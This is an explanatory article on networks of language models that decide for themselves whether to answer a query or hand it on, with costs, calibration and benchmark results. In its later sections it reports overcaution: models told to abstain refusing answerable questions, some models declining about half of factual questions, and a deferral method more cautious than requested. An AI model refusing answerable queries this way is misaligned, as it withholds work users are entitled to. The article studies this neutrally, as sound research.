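# Networks of language models that decide for themselves whether to answer a query or hand it on

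## What does it mean to route queries without a central controller?

Query routing is the task of deciding which of several language models should answer a query. It is needed because models differ in price and ability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the model for everyday work. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists Astra at $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) and $40 per million output tokens, against $2 and $10 for Sol. A user who sends every query to Astra therefore pays four times as much per token, often for queries that Sol would have handled.

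More expensive models also aren't always more capable. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 21 datasets and found that no single model led in every domain. Choosing the model well can therefore raise accuracy as well as save money.

Most routing systems use a central router that assigns every query to a model. A smaller body of work, mostly from 2025 and 2026, removes the router and lets each model decide for itself whether to answer a query or pass it to another model.

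### Two queries, three designs

Suppose a small, cheap model can answer an easy query, such as the price of a $20 shirt after a 25% discount, but only a large, expensive model can answer a hard one, such as a medical exam question that depends on a rare drug interaction.

A central router reads each query and chooses a model before any model has run, so each query needs only one model call. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential example. Its router estimates the probability that a strong model would give a better answer than a weak one, and sends the query to the strong model if that probability reaches a threshold. The shirt question should score low and the drug question high. The router learned its estimates mainly from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers. With GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral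 8x7B as the weak one, the best version closed half the quality gap between them on a set of open-ended questions while sending 13% of queries to GPT-4, compared with 49% for random routing. The paper's largest reported saving, 3.66-fold relative to random routing, comes from this result. On two other benchmarks, of general knowledge and school mathematics, the savings were about 1.4-fold and 1.5-fold.

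In the second design, both queries start at the cheapest model, which writes a full answer that a separate scorer then judges. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used DistilBERT, a small language model, as the scorer. It reads the query and the answer and returns a reliability score between 0 and 1. On a dataset of financial headlines, where the task was to identify which way the gold price was moving, the system learned to ask GPT-J first and accept any answer scoring above 0.96. Otherwise it asked J1-L, another cheap model, with a threshold of 0.37, and it asked GPT-4 only if that answer also fell short. The shirt query would stop at the first model. The drug question would probably reach the last one, and the user would pay for all three answers.

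This arrangement cut costs by 80% on the headlines and was 1.5% more accurate than GPT-4 alone. The accuracy gain came from cases where GPT-4 was wrong and a much cheaper model was right, which made up about 6% of the headlines. For example, GPT-4 misread "Gold off the lows after dismal U.S. GDP data", while the cheaper route got it right. When the aim was only to match the best single model, the savings ranged from 59% to 98% across three datasets. These results are from 2023, when GPT-4 cost 150 times as much per input token as GPT-J, and the method needs labelled examples that resemble the queries it will receive. Li and colleagues tested FrugalGPT on a 2026 pool of 13 flagship models and found it hard to save money without losing accuracy against the best single model.

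In the third design, which has no router or scorer, the query goes first to a small model that judges whether it can answer. In *DiSRouter*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models to reply "I don't know" to queries beyond their ability, which the system treats as an instruction to try the next model. The small model answers the shirt query but refuses the drug question, which passes to the next model. In their measurements, a refusal took between 2% and 5% of the time of an answer, because the model writes only a few words. The design depends on how accurately the model judges its own ability.

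An *agent* is a language model, together with any tools and memory it has, that can receive a query and act on it. To *hand on* a query is to pass it to another agent instead of answering it; papers also use the terms defer, delegate, forward, reject and escalate. Each handover is a *hop*, and the agent that receives the query first is the *entry agent*. In a *cascade*, the agents are in a fixed order, usually from cheapest to most expensive, and each can hand on a query only to the next. In a *tree*, an agent can choose among several agents below it. In a *mesh*, agents have several neighbours and no fixed order. *Self-routing* is any arrangement in which each agent decides for itself whether to answer a query or hand it on.

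### One policy or many

Zheng and colleagues define the difference formally. Let X be the set of queries and M = {m₁, …, m_K} the pool of models, ordered from cheapest to most expensive. A central router is a single policy π: X → M that assigns each query to a model.

A self-routing network has a set of local policies Π = {π₁, …, π_K}, one for each agent. If πᵢ(x) = mᵢ, agent i answers query x. If πᵢ(x) is another agent, agent i passes the query to that agent, which applies its own policy. The query's path ends at the first agent to choose itself. In a cascade of three agents, the shirt query's path is (m₁) and the drug question's is (m₁, m₂, m₃).

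The path always ends because an agent may hand a query only to a more expensive agent, and the last agent must answer. With K agents, a query can make at most K − 1 hops. A mesh has no such order, so it needs another way to prevent queries from looping.

Seen from outside, Π maps each query to the model that finally answers it, just as π does, but the choice is based on different information. In a cascade, the first agent has to assess only itself and needs no information about how many agents come after it.

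### Scoring a routing system

To compare systems that trade accuracy against cost, researchers usually combine the two in one number. The version used here is

utility = accuracy − α × cost,

where α, the *preference factor*, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much cost matters. Zheng and colleagues assign each model a fixed cost between 0 and 1. Two models from their pool, both from the Qwen2.5 family, show what α does. The one with 3 billion parameters was right on 73.1% of queries at a cost of 0.4, and the one with 14 billion on 85.5% at a cost of 0.9.

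| Preference factor | Utility of the 3B model | Utility of the 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 0.731 − 0.08 = 0.651 | 0.855 − 0.18 = 0.675 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.731 − 0.20 = 0.531 | 0.855 − 0.45 = 0.405 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.731 − 0.32 = 0.411 | 0.855 − 0.72 = 0.135 |

The large model scores higher at α = 0.2 and much lower at 0.5. The two models tie at about α = 0.25, where the 12 extra points of accuracy offset the 0.5 of extra cost.

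Utilities from different papers are rarely comparable. The weights can differ in form. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses (1 − λ) × accuracy − λ × cost, which ranks systems the same way as accuracy − α × cost when α = λ/(1 − λ), so an α of 0.5 corresponds to a λ of one third. A more serious problem is that papers differ on which calls count toward cost. Zheng and colleagues count only the model that finally answers, whereas *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds up every call along the way. If the 3B model fails and the 14B model then answers correctly, with α = 0.5, the query's utility is 0.55 when only the last model counts and 0.35 when both do. Counting only the last model is fair enough when agents refuse in a few words, but it would overstate the utility of a FrugalGPT-style cascade, where every model on the path writes a full answer.

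### The oracle

The usual upper bound is the *oracle*, an ideal router that is told in advance which models will solve each query and picks the one with the lowest cost. Since α and the costs never exceed 1, a correct answer scores at least zero and a wrong one at most zero, so this choice also maximises utility. In the Qwen pool, the oracle reached 93% accuracy at an average cost of 0.29, while the 14B model alone reached 85% at 0.90. So on roughly 8% of queries, the largest model failed and some smaller one succeeded.

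Central routers fall well short of the oracle. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives average accuracies from LLMRouterBench of 48.8% for random choice, 68.0% for the best single model, 71.9% for the best router and 91.6% for the oracle. Lu and colleagues tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found the leading ones nearly tied, with even the best configurations 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below the oracle. They attribute this to routers learning which models are good on average but little about which model will get a particular query right. On RouterBench, one of the five benchmarks, queries that only a few models could solve were 13% of the total but accounted for 64% of the gap.

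Part of the gap is illusory, though, because language models answer with some randomness and the oracle picks a model after seeing the results. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives the example of ten models that each have an independent 10% chance of solving a query. The oracle succeeds whenever at least one model does, which has probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%, but a router that must commit to one model beforehand succeeds only 10% of the time. With 11 real models, and again assuming independence, the oracle's surplus from luck was 0.4 points on school mathematics, 3.5 on competition mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions. When Lu and colleagues labelled each model's success by majority over ten attempts, about 93% of the gap remained, so luck seems to explain only a small part of it. These results don't show whether the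 rest can be predicted from the wording of a query.

A cascade is not bound by the limit in the toy case, because it can try a second model after the first fails. But the second try helps only if some part of the system can detect that the first answer was bad.

### Four meanings of "decentralised"

Papers use "decentralised" in at least four senses, which concern who makes the routing decision, who holds the information used to make it, who trains the agents, and who owns them. A system can be decentralised in one sense and fully centralised in another.

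FrugalGPT used 12 models owned and trained by five companies, but one scorer and one set of thresholds determined all the routing. DiSRouter is nearly the reverse. Each agent decides alone, using only its judgement of itself, but one team trained all the agents with the same reward formula, and every agent's instructions contain the same value of α.

Information is the easiest of the four to overlook. *AgentNet* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes its system as fully decentralised, and every agent has its own router and its own memory of past tasks. But when an agent hands a task on, the published algorithm compares the task with a list of abilities for every other agent in the pool, so the agent's local decision relies on information about the whole network.

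A network's shape does not determine whether it has a central controller. Feng and colleagues arranged agents in stars, trees, graphs and chains, then used a central router to pick the model for each position.

### Why remove the controller?

The case for doing without a central controller rests on several claims, each of which depends on a different sense of the term. Yang and colleagues argue that a controller is a single point of failure, so everything stops if it breaks or is overloaded. This is true of a lone controller, but operators can run copies of it, and a plain cascade also has weak points. If the second agent in a line of five fails, no query can reach the third unless someone has built a way around it. Researchers need to test the claim by switching agents off and measuring what still works.

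The second complaint, from Zheng and colleagues, is that adding or updating a model forces a costly retraining of the whole central system, whereas a self-judging agent can simply be added to the line. Existing evidence suggests that central routers don't always need retraining. Ong and colleagues took routers trained without any data from Claude 3 or Llama 3.1 models and used them, unchanged, to choose between a strong and a weak model from each family. The best routers closed half the quality gap while sending under a quarter of queries to the strong model, compared with about half under random assignment. This result may not carry over to a pool of twenty specialists, because a router choosing between two models mostly needs to know whether a query is hard. Self-routing also requires training, since the small open models in DiSRouter each needed two stages of it before their refusals were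 useful.

The privacy argument concerns organisations that want to pool their agents without revealing proprietary data or expertise. Yang and colleagues propose that each agent keep its knowledge locally and share only minimal information about the task. This protects the agents' owners better than it protects the user, because each hop may show the query to another party. A shared directory of abilities also reveals something about each member. A fair test would compare what each party has learned by the time the answer arrives, with and without a central controller.

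Zheng and colleagues also claim that a small outside router cannot assess the limits of a large model as accurately as the model itself can. This is probably the most important claim. The routing plateau gives it some support, since Lu and colleagues conclude that further progress may require evidence beyond the query, such as the beginning of a model's attempt at an answer. An agent judging itself already has that evidence, although a designer could also pass it to a central router.

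## How does an agent judge whether it can answer?

An agent should answer a query when the expected value of answering is at least as high as the expected value of handing on. For two agents, let p be the probability that the first would answer correctly, q the probability that the second would, and c₁ and c₂ their costs. With utility defined as accuracy minus α times cost, answering is worth p − αc₁ and handing on is worth q − αc₂. The first agent should therefore answer when

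p ≥ q − α(c₂ − c₁).

The right-hand side is the first agent's threshold. A more reliable second agent raises it, and a more expensive one lowers it.

For example, the Qwen models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters cost 0.4 and 0.9. The larger model is right 85.5% of the time, so with α = 0.5 the smaller one's threshold is 0.855 − 0.25 = 0.605. If the smaller model has a 70% chance of being right, answering is worth 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 and handing the query on is worth 0.855 − 0.45 = 0.405, so it should answer even though the larger model is more likely to be right. If its chance is only 50%, answering is worth 0.30 and it should hand the query on.

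This example assumes that the large model is equally reliable on every query, but queries that are hard for a small model are usually hard for a large one too. Suppose the small model has a 40% chance of answering a query correctly and the large model has a 60% chance. The threshold falls to 0.35, so the small model should answer even though it will probably be wrong. An agent with low confidence should hand the query on only if the next agent is likely to do enough better to justify its cost. A self-judging agent usually can't estimate q for each query, so designers build an average value into its threshold or its training.

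### When the estimate is wrong

The agent has to estimate p. *Calibration* is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated agent estimates a 70% chance of being right, it is right 70% of the time.

Poor calibration can lead an agent to make the wrong choice. Suppose the small Qwen model has a 50% chance of being right but estimates 70%. Its estimate is above the threshold of 0.605, so it answers, for an expected utility of 0.30 instead of the 0.405 it would get by handing the query on. Underconfidence can also reduce expected utility. If the true chance is 70% but the model estimates 55%, it hands the query on and gets 0.405 instead of 0.50.

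An error matters only if it moves the estimate across the threshold, so estimating 95% when the truth is 70% does no harm here. When an error crosses the threshold, the loss equals the distance from the true probability to the threshold, which can't exceed the error in the estimate. In the overconfident case, the distance was 0.105 and the error was 0.20. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) uses this fact to prove that the average loss is at most the average error in the estimate multiplied by the penalty for a wrong answer. The bound holds at the threshold where answering and handing on are equally good.

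A useful estimate must be calibrated, and it must also be higher for queries the model gets right than for those it gets wrong. The small Qwen model is right on 73.1% of queries. If it estimated 73.1% every time, it would be perfectly calibrated on average, but it would answer every query. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which penalises both poor calibration and failure to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

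### Signals of confidence

The signal that takes the least extra computation, almost none, is the model's own token probabilities. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a spread-out distribution suggests uncertainty. However, many commercial services provide these probabilities only after the answer is complete, or not at all. The probabilities also measure uncertainty about the next token rather than about the facts. A model may split probability between two correct wordings, or assign a high probability to a false date.

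An agent can also state its confidence as a number, which takes one short extra call. In a related method, often called self-checking, the model rereads its own answer and responds "yes" or "no" to whether it is correct. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This takes little more computation than processing the question and answer again, but a model that made a mistake because it lacked the relevant knowledge may not detect it on a second reading.

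An agent can also sample several answers and measure how often they agree, which needs no access to token probabilities. But five answers from the 3B Qwen model would cost 2.0 on the scale used above, more than twice as much as one answer from the 14B model. Agreement is also misleading when a model has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time.

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested stated confidence and self-checking in a cascade of two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The questions came from two school science sets, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and two medical exam sets, MedQA and MedMCQA. For each method, they calculated the accuracy gained per unit of extra cost and compared it with the same figure for replacing the small model with the large one. The table gives the percentage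 difference, so a negative number means the method gained less accuracy for the money than the replacement did.

| Who checks the small model's answer, and how | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, stated confidence | −8.8 | −13.2 | −8.0 | −9.9 |
| Small model, stated confidence averaged over five checks | −12.8 | −19.6 | −21.3 | −15.6 |
| Small model, yes/no probability | −4.4 | −5.2 | −13.6 | −4.8 |
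| Large model, stated confidence | 38.6 | 2.8 | −4.1 | 0.0 |
| Large model, yes/no probability | 118.3 | 38.1 | 5.6 | −3.7 |

The standard errors are between about 9 and 17 points, so most of the small model's results are compatible with no effect. None shows a clear benefit, and repeating the check five times seems to have wasted money. The large gains came only on the science questions, when the 8B model checked the 1B model's answer. This is a problem for self-routing, because the agent in the successful version isn't judging itself.

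Having the large model check an answer can still cost less than having it write a new one, because input tokens cost less than output tokens. Fanconi and van der Schaar calculate the cost of a call by adding the number of input tokens to five times the number of output tokens, then multiplying the total by the model's size. Suppose a question has 100 tokens and an answer has 200. If the 8B model reads both and replies with one token, the cost is 8 × (300 + 5) = 2,440. If it writes its own answer, the cost is 8 × (100 + 1,000) = 8,800. The check costs 28% as much as a new answer, but more than twice as much as the small model's original attempt.

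Raw scores from any of these methods usually need correction. Fanconi and van der Schaar used 100 questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts each score into a probability that the answer is right. An operator would need to repeat this for every agent, and probably again when the type of query changes.

Training can also teach an agent to refuse without producing a number, as in DiSRouter. Each refusal takes little compute, but the operator gets no probability to inspect, and the agent may need more training if prices change. Merely instructing a model to abstain can make it too cautious. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), this instruction stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from giving unsupported answers, but also made them refuse 10% of the questions they could have answered. Newer models may respond differently.

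### Before, during or after the answer

An agent can judge from the query alone, before writing anything, which saves the computation of generating an answer if it hands the query on. It can also write a complete answer first and examine that, but then it has already done the computation even if it hands the query on.

The threshold is lower if the model writes its answer before deciding whether to hand the query on. Once the small Qwen model has written an answer, its cost of 0.4 applies whether it keeps the answer or hands the query on, so that cost drops out of the comparison. The threshold falls from 0.605 to q − αc₂, or 0.855 − 0.45 = 0.405. An answer with a 50% chance of being right is therefore worth keeping, even though that chance was too low to justify writing it.

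An agent can also judge whether it can answer while it is writing, rather than before it starts or after it finishes. If it sees signs of trouble, it can stop early and save the computation needed to finish. Stopping sooner saves more computation, but the agent has less evidence to judge by.

### Stopping partway through

Shaikh treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, which means deciding when to stop collecting evidence and act. The smaller agent keeps a running estimate of the probability that its finished answer will be right. It starts this estimate, called its *competence belief*, at its usual success rate and updates it with each token, using signals such as how spread out the token probabilities are.

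The agent updates its estimated chance of success using Bayes' rule. Suppose it succeeds 60% of the time, so the odds of success are 1.5 to 1. If it then produces a signal that is twice as common in failed answers as in successful ones, the odds halve to 0.75 to 1, a probability of 43%. A second signal of the same strength reduces the probability to 27%. The agent has to learn from earlier answers whose correctness is known how strongly each signal indicates failure.

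The simplest stopping rule compares two options, handing on now or finishing the answer. Let γ be the cost of handing on, κ the cost of each further token, T the length of the full answer and t the number of tokens written so far. If a wrong answer costs 1, the agent should hand on when its belief is below

q − γ + (T − t)κ.

With the Qwen figures, γ is 0.45 and the full answer costs 0.20. The threshold starts at 0.605, falls to 0.505 halfway through the answer and ends at 0.405. The first and last values are the earlier thresholds for judging before and after answering.

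The rule leaves out a third option, which is for the agent to write a little more and then decide. The next few tokens may show whether it should answer, with little extra computation. Shaikh finds the best policy by working backwards. At the last token, the agent compares the penalty for handing the query on with the expected penalty for a wrong answer. At the token before, it compares handing on with accepting the penalty for one more token and then acting optimally, and so on back to the start. Shaikh proves that if the signals are independent of one another once the outcome is fixed, the best policy has a threshold at each step, though the threshold may rise or fall over time.

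A simulation shows how much the third option can matter. The smaller agent succeeded 60% of the time and the larger one 90%, and each answer was 40 tokens long. The simple rule's threshold started at 0.828, above the agent's starting belief of 0.60, so it handed on 62% of queries after one token and reached 93.4% accuracy. The optimal policy waited for more evidence, handed on only 40% of queries and reached 96.0% at a lower cost. But a single fixed threshold, chosen by trial and error, reached 95.8% at the same cost as the optimal policy, so most of the benefit seems to come from accumulating evidence rather than from the backward calculation. All three accuracies exceed the larger agent's 90% partly because the simulation makes that agent equally reliable on easy and hard queries.

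Shaikh also added failed answers whose signals looked like those of successful ones. When these made up 30% of the failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of queries handed on also fell, from 47% to 37%, although it needed to rise. No threshold can fix this, because these failures give the agent no sign that anything is wrong.

The test on real models used Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models. The 1.5-billion-parameter version attempted 257 short Python tasks and could hand them on to the 7-billion-parameter version. Automatic tests determined whether each program worked. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. But the large model solved only 54 (56%) of the 97 tasks that the small one failed. A rule that used 80.9% as the value of q would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of handing on a query that the small model would fail.

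With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the small model handed on 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. The pair solved 74.7% of the tasks while generating 2% fewer tokens than the small model alone. A comparison system that always let the small model finish its answer before deciding whether to hand on the task needed 41% more tokens than the small model alone to reach 75%.

These savings are less impressive in money, because the count treats tokens from both models as equal. If cost is proportional to size, a token from the 7B model costs about 4.7 times as much as one from the small model, and the pair would cost more than the small model alone. The comparison with judging afterwards could also change, depending on how many of each system's tokens came from the large model.

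Shaikh published three predictions before running this test and reports that it confirmed two. The first was that stopping partway would give better accuracy for the same cost than both a central router and a cascade that judges finished answers, but Shaikh tested only the comparison with the cascade. The second was that the competence belief would separate successes from failures better as the answer progressed. The probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher belief than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance) rose from 0.51 near the start to 0.76 at the end, with a plateau in the middle. During part of that plateau, the gap between successes and failures in the raw token signal closed and briefly reversed, which would have misled an agent that reacted to each token separately.

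The third prediction, that the advantage would shrink as calibration got worse, has not been tested on real models. Neither has the optimal-stopping policy, because the experiment used a fixed threshold. The result supports monitoring an answer as it develops, but it comes from one pair of models on one set of short programming tasks.

### Allowing for doubt about the estimate

An estimated 90% chance of answering correctly is less trustworthy when it is based on 20 similar cases than when it is based on 200. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore use a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true probability is unlikely to fall below. A standard 95% lower bound is about 72% if 18 of 20 similar cases were correct, and about 86% if 180 of 200 were. A system that requires 80% reliability would hand the query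 on in the first case and answer it in the second.

Their system applies this idea to groups of models that debate a question. After each round, it summarises the debate as a few numbers, finds the most similar past debates with known outcomes, and calculates a lower bound on the chance that the current answer is right. If the bound exceeds the user's threshold, the system gives the answer. Otherwise, the debate continues or the question goes to a person.

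The user sets a budget for wrong answers in advance. On the datasets where the method answered, it used only 9% to 12% of that budget, automated up to 84% of decisions and was right on up to 96% of those it automated. On the datasets chosen as stress tests, it deferred. The low use of the budget suggests that the method was more cautious than the user had asked for. The guarantee depends on similar-looking debates having similar chances of success, and confidently wrong answers can violate that assumption. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary threshold can match their method's accuracy if someone tunes it for each task. Their method's advantage is that it sets the operating point before deployment.

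Fanconi and van der Schaar also end their cascade with a human expert. They score each answer on the estimated probability that it is right and on the uncertainty in that estimate. If the uncertainty is high, the query goes to the expert. If it is low, the system returns the small model's answer when its confidence is high enough, and otherwise passes the query to the large model. It then returns the large model's answer unless the uncertainty is too high. A weakness of this last step is that it sets no minimum confidence, so the system can return an answer whose chance of being right is reliably estimated at 30%.

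In the main experiment, the penalty for asking the expert was one tenth of the penalty for a wrong answer. If the expert is always right and computing carries no penalty, the two-agent rule sends a query to the expert whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. The system used the expert's answers to adjust its thresholds as it went. On three of the four datasets, its combined penalty for errors, computing and referrals across 1,000 questions was lower than that of either model paired with an expert on its own. The benefit was unclear on MedQA, probably because the confidence estimates were poor.

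The "expert" was the dataset's answer key, so the experiment doesn't show how the cascade performs with people who make mistakes. The system also learns the right answer only when it asks the expert, so it gets no correction when it is confident but wrong.

### How willing are current models to abstain?

An agent that judges whether it can answer must decline the questions it can't. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures this with difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no tools and is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

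The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined, so it measures how often the model guesses. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

Leading models differ widely. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All these figures come from a revised set of 3,000 questions and, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, are not directly comparable with results from the original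 6,000.

For a network, the rate has to be combined with accuracy. The table shows roughly what would happen to 100 of these questions if each model were the entry agent and handed on every question it abstained from. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy for the two Gemini models. Claude's accuracy follows from its overall score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

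| Entry agent | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Handed on or partly correct | Share of correct and wrong answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

Claude can answer more of the questions correctly, but about 17 wrong answers would leave the network without another agent seeing the question. Argon would let through only two, but it would hand on about half the questions. Which is better depends on the cost and ability of the next agent, as in the two-agent rule. Since the models received the same instruction, a designer also can't assume that "answer only if you are confident" sets the same threshold in models from different companies.

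A low guessing rate doesn't prove good self-knowledge. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and the rate doesn't measure how many of the declined questions a model could have answered. Some models do decline too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half.

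Willingness to abstain can change quickly between models. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. An operator who replaces a model with its successor may therefore need to recalibrate the agent, even if the successor is better in every respect.

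## Can a line of self-judging models beat a central router?

In the main published test, a cascade of five self-judging models beat three central routers and two other cascades. Zheng and colleagues, who presented DiSRouter at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found that the self-judging cascade had the highest utility at every preference factor they tried. But its margin over one well-chosen model is smaller than that ranking suggests, and the experiment doesn't show why the cascade won.

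### Teaching a model to refuse

The five agents are Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, at fixed costs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. All but the 14B model can refuse.

Without extra training, the small models were poor at predicting which queries they could answer correctly. When Zheng and colleagues told the 7B model to refuse if it had any doubt, it answered 34% of queries and got 76% of those right. It would have got 74% of the refused queries right, so its refusals were close to random. The 0.5B model was less accurate on the queries it answered (32%) than on those it refused (38%).

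The first training stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Each model attempts every training query several times. If its success rate on a query is below 1 − α, the example response is "I don't know". Otherwise, the example is the model's own reasoning and answer, in a standard format. For instance, a query that the model solves in six attempts out of ten is paired with a refusal at α = 0.2, where the cut-off is 0.8, and with an answer at α = 0.5 or 0.8. The examples contain equal numbers of answers and refusals so that the model doesn't learn to favour either.

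The agent receives α as one of three written instructions rather than as a number. These range from answering only when completely certain to refusing only when there is no hope of a correct answer. One trained model can therefore serve all three settings.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model responds to each query eight times. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and a refusal earns a value in between, which falls as α rises. The reward depends only on the agent's own response, so each agent can train separately. Each stage used 10,000 queries from seven datasets of school mathematics, science, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

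*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes a similar system called SATER. Like DiSRouter, SATER trains the models in the pool to reject queries when their confidence is low, but it also trains them to prefer short responses.

### The results, and a missing baseline

GraphRouter was the strongest central router in the comparison. It takes written descriptions of the tasks and models, uses a graph neural network (a network that learns from the links between items) to predict each model's performance and cost on a query, and picks the model with the highest predicted utility. Zheng and colleagues trained it separately for each α. FORC, another central router, uses a small language model to predict each model's score from the query.

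The last row of the table gives the utility of sending every query to whichever single model is best at that α. It is calculated from the accuracy and cost they list for each model and is not part of their comparison, which included only the largest and smallest models as fixed choices.

| System | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DiSRouter, both stages | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
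| DiSRouter, first stage only | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| GraphRouter | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| FORC | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| FrugalGPT | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| AutoMix | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| RouteLLM | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Best single model | 0.67 (14B) | 0.53 (3B) | 0.43 (1.5B) |

DiSRouter leads GraphRouter by between 0.05 and 0.08. At α = 0.5, both answered 77% of queries correctly, but DiSRouter's average cost was 0.32 and GraphRouter's was 0.46. At α = 0.2, their accuracies were 81% and 82%, and their costs were 0.40 and 0.68. Lai and Ye (2026) report in *When Routing Collapses* that existing routers tend to default to the most expensive model as the budget grows, which fits GraphRouter's higher cost at α = 0.2.

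However, GraphRouter beat the best single model by at most 0.02, and at α = 0.5 it had no advantage. So in this experiment, beating the best central router meant beating one that had learned little more than which model to use for every query.

Zheng and colleagues report that DiSRouter reached at least 74% of the oracle's utility. That figure overstates DiSRouter's advantage, because the best single model already reached between 61% and 77%. At each α, DiSRouter closed about 30% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle, more than any of the other systems did.

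The second training stage made the most difference when cost was weighted most heavily. At α = 0.8, it cut the average cost from 0.42 to 0.29 and lowered accuracy by only two points. With the first stage alone, DiSRouter did no better at this setting than the 1.5B model by itself.

### New domains and missing agents

A router trained on some datasets may fail on others. Zheng and colleagues tested all the systems on three datasets that none had trained on, which were SQuAD (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and HeadQA (medical exams). At the three values of α, DiSRouter scored 0.62, 0.48 and 0.39, GraphRouter scored 0.56, 0.39 and 0.37, and the oracle scored 0.82, 0.72 and 0.63.

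The ranking held, but the gain over a single model shrank. The best fixed choices on these unfamiliar datasets were the 14B model at α = 0.2, with a utility of 0.56, and the 1.5B model at the other two settings, with 0.45 and 0.39. DiSRouter's advantage was therefore about 0.06 and 0.03 at the first two settings, and zero at the third, where cost mattered most. However, an operator wouldn't know the best fixed choice for a new domain in advance. One who relied on the training datasets would have picked the 3B model at α = 0.5 and scored only 0.42.

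The agents did adapt in one way, by refusing more queries on the new datasets, which was the right response because all five models were less accurate on them. At α = 0.2, DiSRouter's average cost rose from 0.40 on the familiar datasets to 0.67 on the new ones.

Zheng and colleagues removed the 0.5B and 7B models to test whether agents can be taken out without retraining. The remaining three scored 0.73, 0.60 and 0.52 on the familiar datasets, almost the same as all five had. This result supports the claim that the line is modular, but it also suggests that the two removed agents contributed very little. Zheng and colleagues instead read the small drop as evidence that the full line makes good use of them.

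Adding an agent is harder than removing one, because the new agent must be trained first. In a further test, Zheng and colleagues replaced the three smallest agents with newly trained versions of Google's Gemma-3-1B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The line scored 0.71, 0.54 and 0.38, higher than every router they tested. They don't list Phi-4-mini's cost or accuracy, but their other figures imply a cost of about 0.5 and an accuracy of about 77%. Phi-4-mini alone would then score roughly 0.52 at α = 0.5 and 0.37 at α = 0.8, so the line's margin over one good model is again thin. This may be partly because Gemma refused too many queries. At α = 0.8, where it should have refused least, it answered only 12% of queries and refused many others that it would have got right, though some of those would have been lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

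RouteLLM's routers worked unchanged on new pairs of models, and a central router can do the same for a much larger pool. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum et al., 2026) describes each model by its results on a set of representative prompts, so its router can choose among more than 30 models that weren't used to train it. Adding a model requires running it on those prompts, which is much less work than two stages of training.

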